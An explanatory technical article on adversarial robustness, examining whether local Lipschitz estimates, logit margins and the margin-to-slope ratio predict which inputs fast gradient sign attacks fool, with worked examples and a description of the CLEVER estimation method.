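# Whether local Lipschitz estimates predict which inputs are vulnerable to fast gradient sign attacks

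## The fast gradient sign attack, decision margins and local Lipschitz constants

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Neural networks that label photographs accurately are prone to such errors, but a change that flips the label of one image may not flip the label of another. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest ways to produce these changes. A local Lipschitz estimate measures how fast a classifier's output can change near one input. It seems natural to expect that FGSM will cause errors on inputs with high estimates and not on inputs with low ones. Testing this requires careful definitions of these terms and of what counts as a vulnerable input.

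### Scores, loss and the logit margin

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score (a logit) for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If a network gives a photograph 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the decision is "cat" and the margin is 1.8. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the margin this way. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the true class's score, which makes the margin negative when the classifier is wrong. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs.

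Training minimizes a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With only two classes, it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true class's score minus the other score, so the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. With more classes, the loss also depends on the lower-ranked scores, so the margin alone doesn't determine it.

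An attacker keeps the trained network's weights fixed and examines how the loss changes with the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per feature (for an image, per pixel value), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass.

### FGSM and the attacks that repeat it

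Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the following attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the true class, ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input, and epsilon (ε) is the largest change the attacker may make to any one feature. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every feature with a nonzero entry moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

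The formula follows from treating the loss as a linear function near x. If g is the gradient and δ the perturbation, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size epsilon and the same sign as gᵢ. The total rise is epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For example, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and an epsilon of 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.08.

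That sum of absolute entries is the dual norm for FGSM, meaning the gradient norm that matches the attacker's limit, and a different limit requires a different norm. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) works out the case where the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The best single step then follows the gradient itself, and the rise is proportional to the gradient's Euclidean length.

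For a linear model with n features and weights of average magnitude m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that an FGSM step changes the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single feature changes by more than ε. They tested the attack on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear argument is exact for such a model, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. At an ε of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits at the same ε. It still classified roughly one digit in ten correctly, and a useful predictor would have to identify which ones.

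FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and moves the whole distance in one step. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so the direction that was best at the start may not be best further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by taking many small steps, a method called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM). At each step they computed the gradient again, moved each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and clipped the result to keep every pixel within epsilon of its original value. Their rule gives ten steps for an epsilon of 8.

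Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated signed steps, bringing the result back within the limit after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from a random point within that limit instead of from the input itself. FGSM and PGD are still often used together in testing. For example, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) uses both, with PGD as the stronger attack.

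### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The gradient at x describes the classifier at x and nowhere else. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) puts it loosely as a bound on slope: if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most kε. Written out for an output h, the condition is

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ k · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

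and the smallest k that satisfies it is the global Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function on a convex domain this equals the largest gradient norm found anywhere in the domain (strictly, the supremum), a standard result that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include in their survey of the field.

The output h can be a single score, the loss, or the difference between two scores. The difference matters most for decisions, because a decision changes where the leading score and another score become equal. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, call the Lipschitz constant of that difference the cross-Lipschitz constant.

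The local Lipschitz constant of h at an input x is the largest value of |h(u) − h(v)| / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of distinct points u and v in the ball of radius R around x.

The local constant depends on R as well as on x. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the constant can only grow or stay the same as R increases. Suppose the margin falls at a rate of 1 for the first 0.3 units in any direction from some input, and at a rate of 10 after that. The local constant of the margin is then 1 for R = 0.1 and 10 for R = 0.5. For a smooth function, the constant approaches the norm of the gradient at x as R shrinks to zero. This norm is the slope, and it is the simplest local Lipschitz estimate.

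The radius R also limits what one can conclude. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use the local constant to derive a distance within which no perturbation can change the decision, and they cap that distance at R. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a software library, describes their method and explains that the distance is capped because the estimated constant might not apply to larger perturbations.

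The local Lipschitz constant can differ between inputs, but the global constant is a single number for the whole classifier, so it can't distinguish the images that FGSM fools from those it doesn't. Finlay and colleagues make this point against using the global constant to judge individual images. Dividing each input's logit margin by the global constant still gives a different safe distance for each input, but the margin alone then determines their order.

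Hein and Andriushchenko also objected to the global constant because an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and those transitions alone would determine its global constant. A local constant can reflect how flat the classifier is around a particular input. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants.

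Asante and colleagues prove that the local Lipschitz constant can provide information that the margin and the loss don't. For any three thresholds, there is a classifier and an input with a margin above the first, a loss below the second, and a local Lipschitz constant above the third. They conclude that an input may look safe and still lie in an unstable region. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a linear classifier with steep weights and a large enough offset meets all three conditions. If its offset is large relative to its weights, the decision boundary is still far from the input. A high local constant matters only relative to the margin, so the theory uses the margin-to-slope ratio, which is the logit margin divided by the slope of that margin.

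### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

Studies call an input vulnerable on any of three grounds:

- FGSM succeeds at a fixed epsilon. This is a yes-or-no result for each input.
- The critical epsilon is small. The critical epsilon is the smallest epsilon at which FGSM changes the classifier's decision on that input.
- The input margin is small. The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the decision, whether or not FGSM would find it.

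The critical epsilon gives only an upper bound on the input margin. If FGSM succeeds at an epsilon of 0.03, the critical epsilon is at most 0.03. The input margin, if measured by the largest change to any feature, cannot exceed the critical epsilon, because it is the size of the smallest successful perturbation and the FGSM perturbation is one that succeeds. Weng and colleagues state the general rule that the size of the perturbation found by any attack is an upper bound on the minimum.

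An input that survives FGSM may still have a small margin, because FGSM moves it in only one direction and the decision may change a short distance away in another. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and then attacked it. Its accuracy was 87.3% without an attack. At an epsilon of 8 (out of 255), its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so at least 10.3% of the test images were classified correctly under FGSM but misclassified under PGD. A score that flagged those images would correctly indicate a small input margin but wrongly predict that FGSM succeeds. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) therefore treats FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength. Failing against it shows that a model is not robust, but passing does not establish that a model is robust.

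An FGSM attack can fail at an epsilon above the input's critical epsilon. As epsilon grows, FGSM moves the input along a straight line, which can enter the region of a wrong class and leave it again, so an attack may succeed at an epsilon of 0.02 and fail at 0.03.

Lipschitz theory applies most directly to the input margin, since a bound on the rate of change covers perturbations in every direction. The input margin is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. Computing it exactly is generally intractable for deep networks, so Ngnawé and colleagues approximate it with an attack that searches for the nearest point where the decision changes. FGSM results are exact and take little compute, but they describe only one attack.

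### What it means for a score to predict

A local Lipschitz estimate and a critical epsilon are in different units, so there is no reason for the two numbers to match. The test is whether the estimate puts inputs in the right order, with the more vulnerable ones first. Take four invented images, all of which the classifier labels correctly before the attack:

| Image | Local Lipschitz estimate | Critical epsilon | FGSM at epsilon 0.03 |
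|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.01 | succeeds |
| B | 4 | 0.02 | succeeds |
| C | 6 | 0.04 | fails |
| D | 2 | 0.08 | fails |

Kendall tau compares the two orderings pair by pair. Four images make six pairs. In five of them, the image with the higher estimate also has the smaller critical epsilon, as expected. The exception is B and C, where B is easier to fool but has the lower estimate. Kendall tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, or (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means identical orderings, −1 means reversed orderings, and unrelated orderings give values near 0. The sign is positive here because both orderings run from most to least vulnerable; correlating the estimate with the critical epsilon itself would give −0.67 for the same data.

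AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs only the yes-or-no column. It is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable input has a higher score than a randomly chosen resistant one, with ties counting half. At an epsilon of 0.03, there are four pairs of vulnerable and resistant images (A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D). The estimate ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. If FGSM keeps succeeding above the critical epsilon, then at an epsilon of 0.05 image C is also vulnerable, D is the only resistant image, and the AUROC rises to 1 even though the estimates have not changed. AUROC therefore depends on the epsilon chosen, and it is undefined when FGSM fools every input or none.

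Both measures make sense only for inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, because a misclassified input has no correct decision to overturn. Finlay and colleagues assign misclassified inputs an adversarial distance of zero, which puts them at the top of the vulnerability ranking without any attack. FGSM may never change the decision on such an input, because a step that raises the loss can push it deeper into the wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure how many adversarial images stop working after being printed and photographed, because they count only images that the network originally classified correctly.

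Including inputs that the classifier already gets wrong can change the result a good deal. Adding a fifth image of this kind to the table, and counting it as vulnerable, would raise the AUROC at an epsilon of 0.03 from 0.75 to 0.83 if the image's estimate were 10, but lower it to 0.5 if the estimate were 1.

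## What theory predicts: margin divided by slope

The linear approximation behind FGSM also predicts roughly when the attack will succeed. The attack has to close the gap between the input's loss or margin and the value at which the decision changes. Dividing this gap by the slope, which is the amount each unit of epsilon closes, gives an estimate of the critical epsilon. A local Lipschitz estimate supplies the slope but not the gap.

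### From the loss to a critical epsilon

Finlay and colleagues start from the loss. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at the input and ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ for the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient, which is the dual norm for FGSM. After one FGSM step the loss is

ℓ(x′) = ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + an error of order ε²

Suppose the decision changes when the loss reaches some value ℓ₀. Dropping the error term and solving for epsilon gives

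critical ε ≈ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

Finlay and colleagues conclude that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks, and they go on to test this. The formula supports their conclusion for images with the same loss. When the losses differ, the margin in the numerator differs too, and an image with a large gradient may also have a large margin.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so a small gradient doesn't make the step smaller, though the step should have less effect.

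With two classes, the threshold ℓ₀ is log 2, or about 0.69, the loss at which the true class's probability falls to one half and the decision changes. With ten classes there is no single threshold. If the loss is below 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the decision is right. If the loss is above log 10, about 2.30, the true class has less than a tenth, so another class must be more probable. Between those values, the decision depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Finlay and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of labels as an upper bound on ℓ₀.

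*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) avoids the problem by using a different loss, the highest wrong-class output minus the true class's output. This loss is the negative of the margin, computed from probabilities, so the decision changes exactly where the loss is zero.

### The margin-to-slope ratio

The same derivation works for the logit margin m(x). With two classes, an FGSM step lowers the margin by about ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁, and the decision changes when the margin reaches zero:

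critical ε ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

For a linear two-class model the ratio is exact. The margin is then w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and its gradient is w at every input. FGSM moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. If w is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the margin is 0.2, the critical epsilon is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. No other perturbation within the same limit lowers the margin further, so the input margin is also 0.25. (This ignores the limits on pixel values, which can stop a feature from moving the full distance.)

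In such a model every input has the same slope, so the margin alone ranks inputs perfectly by vulnerability. The slope can help only when it varies between inputs, which requires a nonlinear model or more than two classes.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own ratio, and the smallest one matters. Suppose a network gives a photograph 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 2.6 for "fox". The gap to "dog" is 1.8 and the gap to "fox" is 2.4. If the slopes of these gaps are 90 for "dog" and 240 for "fox", the ratios are 0.02 and 0.01, so the decision boundary with "fox" is closer even though "dog" has the higher score. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on this rule. The attack computes the ratio for every wrong class, picks the smallest, and takes a step that would just reach that boundary if the scores were linear. If the decision hasn't changed,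 it recomputes everything at the new point and repeats. When the limit is on the largest change to any feature, a DeepFool step in a two-class model is an FGSM step with epsilon set to the margin-to-slope ratio.

FGSM uses the sign of the loss gradient. For cross-entropy, this gradient is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the gradient of the difference between that class's score and the true class's score, weighted by that class's probability. The most probable wrong classes therefore get the most weight, even if another class has a nearer boundary. In a linear model with several classes, the smallest ratio of margin to slope still equals the input margin, but the critical epsilon can be larger because the FGSM step may point partly toward a different class.

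The ratio also gives a finite critical epsilon whenever the slope is above zero, but real networks don't always have one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, FGSM failed to fool the network on some images even with a very large epsilon.

### Three inputs that neither slope nor margin ranks correctly

In this example, a two-class model classifies three inputs correctly, and the margin is linear over the distances involved, so the ratio is exact.

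| Input | Margin | Slope | Critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

The correct order, most vulnerable first, is B, A, C. Ranking by slope gives A, B, C, because A is the steepest. Ranking by margin gives C, B, A, because C is the closest to a tie. The Kendall tau with the correct order is 0.33 for the slope and −0.33 for the margin.

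At an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.031, FGSM succeeds only on B. The slope correctly ranks B as more vulnerable than C but wrongly ranks it as less vulnerable than A, so its AUROC is 0.5. The margin correctly ranks B as more vulnerable than A but wrongly ranks it as less vulnerable than C, so its AUROC is also 0.5. At an epsilon of 0.045, FGSM succeeds on A and B but not C, so the slope has an AUROC of 1 and the margin has an AUROC of 0.

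| Score used for the ranking | AUROC at 8/255 | AUROC at 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (high = vulnerable) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Margin (low = vulnerable) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Margin-to-slope ratio (low = vulnerable) | 1 | 1 |

The slope gets a perfect AUROC at 0.045 even though it still ranks A and B in the wrong order, because FGSM fools both and their order no longer affects the AUROC. A researcher who tested at only one epsilon could therefore conclude that the slope is an excellent predictor and the margin a terrible one, while another who tested the same inputs at a smaller epsilon would find both useless.

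### What the gradient of the loss already contains

Many studies measure the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the margin, and the two can rank inputs differently. With two classes the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Differentiating it gives

∇ℓ(x) = −(1 − p) · ∇m(x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss gradient is the margin gradient times one minus that probability, with the sign reversed because the loss rises as the margin falls. Since 1 − p is positive, it has no effect on the signs of the entries beyond that reversal. FGSM takes exactly the same step whether the attacker raises the loss or lowers the margin.

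The size of the gradient does change. A confident input has a small 1 − p, so its loss is flat even where its margin is steep. A slope computed from the loss therefore already contains the margin, and if it predicts attacks well, some of the credit may belong to the margin. For the three inputs above:

| Input | 1 − p | Slope of the loss | Critical epsilon estimated from the loss | True critical epsilon |
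|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | 1.8 | 0.375 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.269 | 10.8 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.378 | 3.8 | 0.058 | 0.05 |

The slope of the loss ranks the inputs B, C, A. It correctly puts B first, which the slope of the margin does not, but it puts A last because the model is so confident on it. Its AUROC is 1 at an epsilon of 8/255, which is higher than for the margin's slope, and 0.5 at 0.045, which is lower.

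The fourth column uses the formula of Finlay and colleagues with ℓ₀ = log 2. All three estimates are too high, the one for A by a factor of more than nine. The loss curve steepens as the margin shrinks, so a straight line drawn from a confident input underestimates how fast the loss will rise. For a linear margin, the loss-based estimate is never below the margin-to-slope ratio, and the error grows with confidence. The margin-to-slope ratio avoids this error because it doesn't involve the logarithm and the exponential.

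The ranking by the slope of the loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of the model's scores by ten doesn't change its decisions, the steps FGSM takes or the critical epsilons. The margins and their slopes both fall by a factor of ten, so their ratio stays the same. But the slopes of the loss become 4.0 for A, 1.9 for B and 0.5 for C, which moves A from the smallest slope to the largest.

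Finlay and Oberman use a similar argument to explain one way small gradients can be misleading. Some defences raise the temperature of the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), which divides the scores by a constant. This makes the gradients smaller, but it also pushes the probabilities toward equality, which shrinks the gap an attacker has to close. They conclude that shrinking both the gradients and the gap does not improve robustness.

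### The norm has to match the attack

Many Lipschitz estimates use the gradient's Euclidean length instead of the sum of absolute entries that matches FGSM, which can reverse the order. Take two inputs with a margin of 0.2 and these margin gradients:

| Margin gradient | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute entries | Critical epsilon for FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.067 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.05 |

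FGSM needs a smaller epsilon to fool the second input because it can change all four features at once, even though the first input is steeper by Euclidean length. An attacker with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length would need 0.067 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so each norm ranks the inputs correctly for its own attack.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain that the dual norm appears because the attacker chooses each feature's change to suit its gradient entry. The effects of these changes add up, whereas those of random noise would mostly cancel.

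How much the mismatch matters depends on how evenly each gradient is spread over the features. For n features, the sum of absolute entries is between 1 and √n times the Euclidean length. The ratio is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and √n when all entries have the same magnitude. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the ratio can be anything from 1 to about 55. If the gradients of all images were spread to the same degree, the two norms would rank the images identically. A Euclidean estimate can therefore still rank inputs fairly well for FGSM, but it adds an error unrelated to whether Lipschitz estimates work.

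Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the effect of FGSM on a linear model grows in proportion to the number of features, n. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the typical size of a weight falls as 1/√n, so the effect grows only as √n. They prove that this also holds for common deep networks before training. Going from images of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of features by 49 and the expected effect of a given epsilon by 7.

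### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The slope describes the classifier only at the input, so the ratio can be too high or too low. Avant and Morgansen (2021) note in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that the gradients at one point estimate local sensitivity but generally provide no meaningful guarantee. The local Lipschitz constant does provide a guarantee, because it covers every point the perturbation can reach.

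Let mⱼ(x) be the predicted class's score minus the score of class j, and let Lⱼ be the local Lipschitz constant of that difference within radius R of x, in the norm that limits the attack. No perturbation smaller than

min( R, mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ for each wrong class j )

can change the decision. The reason is that the difference starts at mⱼ(x) and falls by at most Lⱼ per unit of distance, so it can't reach zero before mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this for classifiers with continuous gradients. Weng and colleagues extended the proof to networks that use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that the gradient jumps at zero.

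In a linear two-class model, the margin-to-slope ratio equals the critical epsilon, and the guaranteed distance equals both if R is large enough. In a nonlinear model, the three can differ. The guaranteed distance is at most the input margin, which is at most the critical epsilon. The margin-to-slope ratio can be larger or smaller than the critical epsilon, but it is at least the margin divided by the local constant, because the local constant is at least as large as the slope.

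The guarantee is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The local constant is the steepest rate at which the margin changes anywhere in the ball, including where the margin rises and the input becomes safer. An attack may meet that rate only briefly or not at all. For example, if the margin along a line is 1 + 0.01·sin(1000t), where t is the distance from the input, its steepest rate is 10, so the guarantee covers a distance of only 0.1. But the margin never falls below 0.99, so no attack along that line can succeed. The slope at t = 0 is also 10, so the margin-to-slope ratio wrongly predicts success at 0.1.

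The choice of radius has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the margin falls at a rate of 1 for the first 0.3 units and at a rate of 10 after that. If it starts at 1, the decision changes at a distance of 0.37. The local constant is 10 with R = 0.5, which gives a guarantee of 0.1, and 1 with R = 0.3, which gives a guarantee of 0.3. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the largest guarantee over all radii.

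Avant and Morgansen use a slightly different local constant, which compares every point in the region with the input instead of comparing all pairs of points. This is enough for the guarantee because an attack always starts at the input, and the resulting constant can't be larger than the usual one. In this example it is 4.6 for R = 0.5, which raises the guarantee from 0.1 to 0.22.

Because the guarantee is only a lower limit, it doesn't show which of two inputs is more vulnerable. If one input is guaranteed safe up to 0.01 and another up to 0.02, FGSM may still fool the second at a smaller perturbation. A local Lipschitz constant can be useful for ranking only if the gap between the guarantee and the true distance is similar across inputs, or small compared with the differences between them, and the theorem doesn't ensure either condition.

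The guarantee also depends on which output the constant describes. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives a version from the constant L of the full vector of scores. In the Euclidean norm, the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector, so a margin of at least √2 · L · c is enough to guarantee a distance c. One constant then covers all the classes, but the guarantee can be very loose. If moving the input one unit in some direction raises the "cat" and "dog" scores by 100 each, the vector's constant is at least 141, even though the difference between the two scores doesn't change.

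### A large margin with a large local constant

The theorem of Asante and colleagues, published in October 2026, concerns inputs that have a large margin, a small loss and a high local Lipschitz constant. Their proof constructs a two-class model with scores

f₁(z) = A − n · (z − x₀)·u and f₂(z) = 0

where x₀ is the input, u is a direction of length 1, and A and n are positive numbers. At x₀ the margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)). The scores change at a rate of n along u, so the local constant is n at any radius. Since A and n are independent, one can choose them to meet any thresholds for the three quantities.

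In this model the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is A/n, so vulnerability depends on both numbers. With n = 1,000, the distance is 0.01 if A = 10 and 10 if A = 10,000. Both inputs have a loss below 0.0001 and a local Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but the second is a thousand times further from the boundary. For FGSM, the relevant distance is A/n divided by the sum of the absolute entries of u, which is √d if u is spread evenly over d features.

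### The same condition for text

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (June 2026) reached a condition of the same form for text classifiers. Their attacker paraphrases a sentence instead of changing pixels. A second language model measures how far the paraphrase has moved from the original meaning, and the attacker must keep that distance within a budget η. Because text is discrete, they model paraphrases near a given sentence as a continuous set of small changes.

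They define a sensitivity for each sentence, which is the furthest that a paraphrase can move the classifier's score toward the decision boundary per unit of budget, in the linear approximation. If γ is the distance of the current score from the boundary, the attacker can change the decision if and only if

η × sensitivity > γ

The smallest budget that can flip a sentence is therefore γ divided by the sensitivity, which is the margin-to-slope ratio with a different measure of distance. An attacker with a given budget can flip the sentences whose ratio is below that budget. Under the same linear assumption, FGSM's success rate on a two-class model at a given epsilon would be the share of inputs with a ratio below epsilon.

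When the score isn't linear, the prediction also depends on r, the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. Some perturbation within the budget flips the classification if η times the sensitivity exceeds γ + r, and none does if it is below γ − r. With γ = 1 and r = 0.2, a flip is therefore guaranteed to exist when the predicted change is above 1.2 and ruled out when it is below 0.8. Between those values, the condition doesn't determine the outcome. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the budget, so the condition is most reliable for small perturbations.

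A cruder test in the same paper uses the largest movement of the classifier's whole internal representation instead of the sensitivity of the score. Passing this test rules out a flip in the linear model, but failing it doesn't mean a flip is possible, because the representation may move in a direction that hardly affects the score. A Lipschitz constant for all the scores together has the same weakness.

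### Random networks where one step is enough

These ratios work only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the length of the attack. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that it does in a network that has a single hidden layer and random weights and classifies by the sign of its one output. The hidden layer can be wider than the number of input features d, as long as its width grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

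The proof bounds both the margin and the slope. For an input of length √d, the output is very likely to be no larger than some constant, and the gradient's length is very likely to be at least some other constant. The gradient also barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign, and this step is about 1/√d times as long as the input. The theorem covers steps along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses the gradient's sign. But if the gradient's entries have similar sizes, FGSM would need an epsilon of order 1/√d, which also gives a step of constant Euclidean length and stays within the near-linear region.

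Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extended the result to random convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that one gradient step of constant length changes the decision with probability at least 0.95. The proof requires that the number of layers is fixed, that layers don't widen much from one to the next, and that the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

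Their proof sketch follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. It requires that the output be at most a, that the gradient's length be at least C, and that the gradient change by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so the output falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, more than enough to cross zero.

The same conditions limit the error of the margin-to-slope ratio. If the gradient changes by at most a third of its initial length, the margin falls along the initial gradient direction at two thirds to four thirds of the initial rate. The decision therefore changes at 0.75 to 1.5 times the predicted distance. The ratio is certain to rank two inputs correctly if their ratios differ by more than a factor of two, but it may misrank closer pairs.

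These theorems explain why almost every input to a random network is vulnerable, but they suggest that the slope has little effect on how inputs rank by vulnerability. In the model of Bubeck and colleagues, the gradient's length is nearly the same for all inputs of a given length, while the output roughly follows a normal distribution, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on the margin. Neither theorem covers trained networks, in which slopes may differ much more between inputs and the gradient may change faster along the step.

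## How a local Lipschitz constant is estimated for one input

The margin-to-slope ratio uses only the slope at the input, which is easy to compute. The guarantee depends on the local Lipschitz constant, which takes too much computation to find exactly for a large network. Researchers instead estimate it from the gradient at the input, gradients at sampled neighbours, observed changes in the output, or provable bounds.

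| Estimate | Relation to the true local constant | Cost per score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the input | Lower bound | One backward pass |
| Largest gradient norm among sampled neighbours | Lower bound | One backward pass per sample |
| Largest output change divided by distance | Lower bound | One forward pass per sample |
| Certified bound | Upper bound | Varies; exponential time at worst for exact methods |

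An estimator that always returns half the true constant still ranks inputs correctly, but one whose relative error varies between inputs may not. Suppose inputs A and B have true constants of 30 and 20, and the estimator returns 60% of the first and 95% of the second. The estimates are then 18 and 19, which reverses the order. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues compare estimators by tightness, computational demand and scalability, none of which determines whether the estimates rank inputs correctly.

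### The gradient at the input

The gradient norm at the input is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant at every radius, because the ball always contains the input. One backward pass computes it for one score difference, but a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 differences to check. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the slope of the full vector of scores. They estimated that doing this for all 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, would take almost as much computation as training ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on them.

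The bound can be far too low because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The slope is exact for the piece that contains the input but gives no information about neighbouring pieces. An input in a small, flat piece with steep neighbours therefore gets a low estimate and may rank as safer than an input in a moderately steep piece that extends far in every direction.

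At a border the gradient doesn't exist, so the software has to substitute a value. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. The computed gradient therefore isn't even a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. They also prove that almost every choice of network weights avoids this problem.

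### Gradients at sampled neighbours

Drawing random points from the ball and keeping the largest gradient norm gives a better lower bound, which can only rise as the number of samples grows. If a steep region fills a fraction p of the ball's volume, at least one of N samples lands in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a region that fills a millionth of the ball, this probability is 0.1% with 1,000 samples and 40% with 512,000.

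Two inputs with the same true constant can therefore get very different estimates, depending on the volume of the steep regions around them. That volume also does not predict the effect of FGSM, because FGSM moves the input along a single line, which may pass through a small steep region or miss a large one.

Khromov and Singh tested how much larger a network's slope is between its training points than at them. They trained a small network on 45 points from three classes, all within a square. The largest slope at the training points was 135.8, and the largest among a million points covering the square was 144.2. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest slopes for an 18-layer network and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at these averages were larger than at ordinary images, but less than twice as large. In neither test did they search for the steepest point near a particular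 input.

In the small example, the network was steepest near the decision boundaries. If this is also true of a larger classifier, the local constant for a given radius will be higher for inputs within that radius of a boundary than for other inputs. The constant would then predict vulnerability partly because it measures distance to the boundary.

### The CLEVER algorithm

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), the method of Weng and colleagues, uses sampled gradients to estimate a maximum that the samples themselves may have missed. For an input x with predicted class c, it works as follows:

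1. Pick a wrong class j and form the score difference g, the score of c minus the score of j.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around x. Compute the dual norm of the gradient of g at each point and keep the largest value.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 500 such maxima, one per batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its end point a as the local Lipschitz constant of g.
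5. Compute g(x)/a, or use R if that is smaller. This is the score for class j.
6. Repeat for every other wrong class and keep the smallest score.

Under a reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

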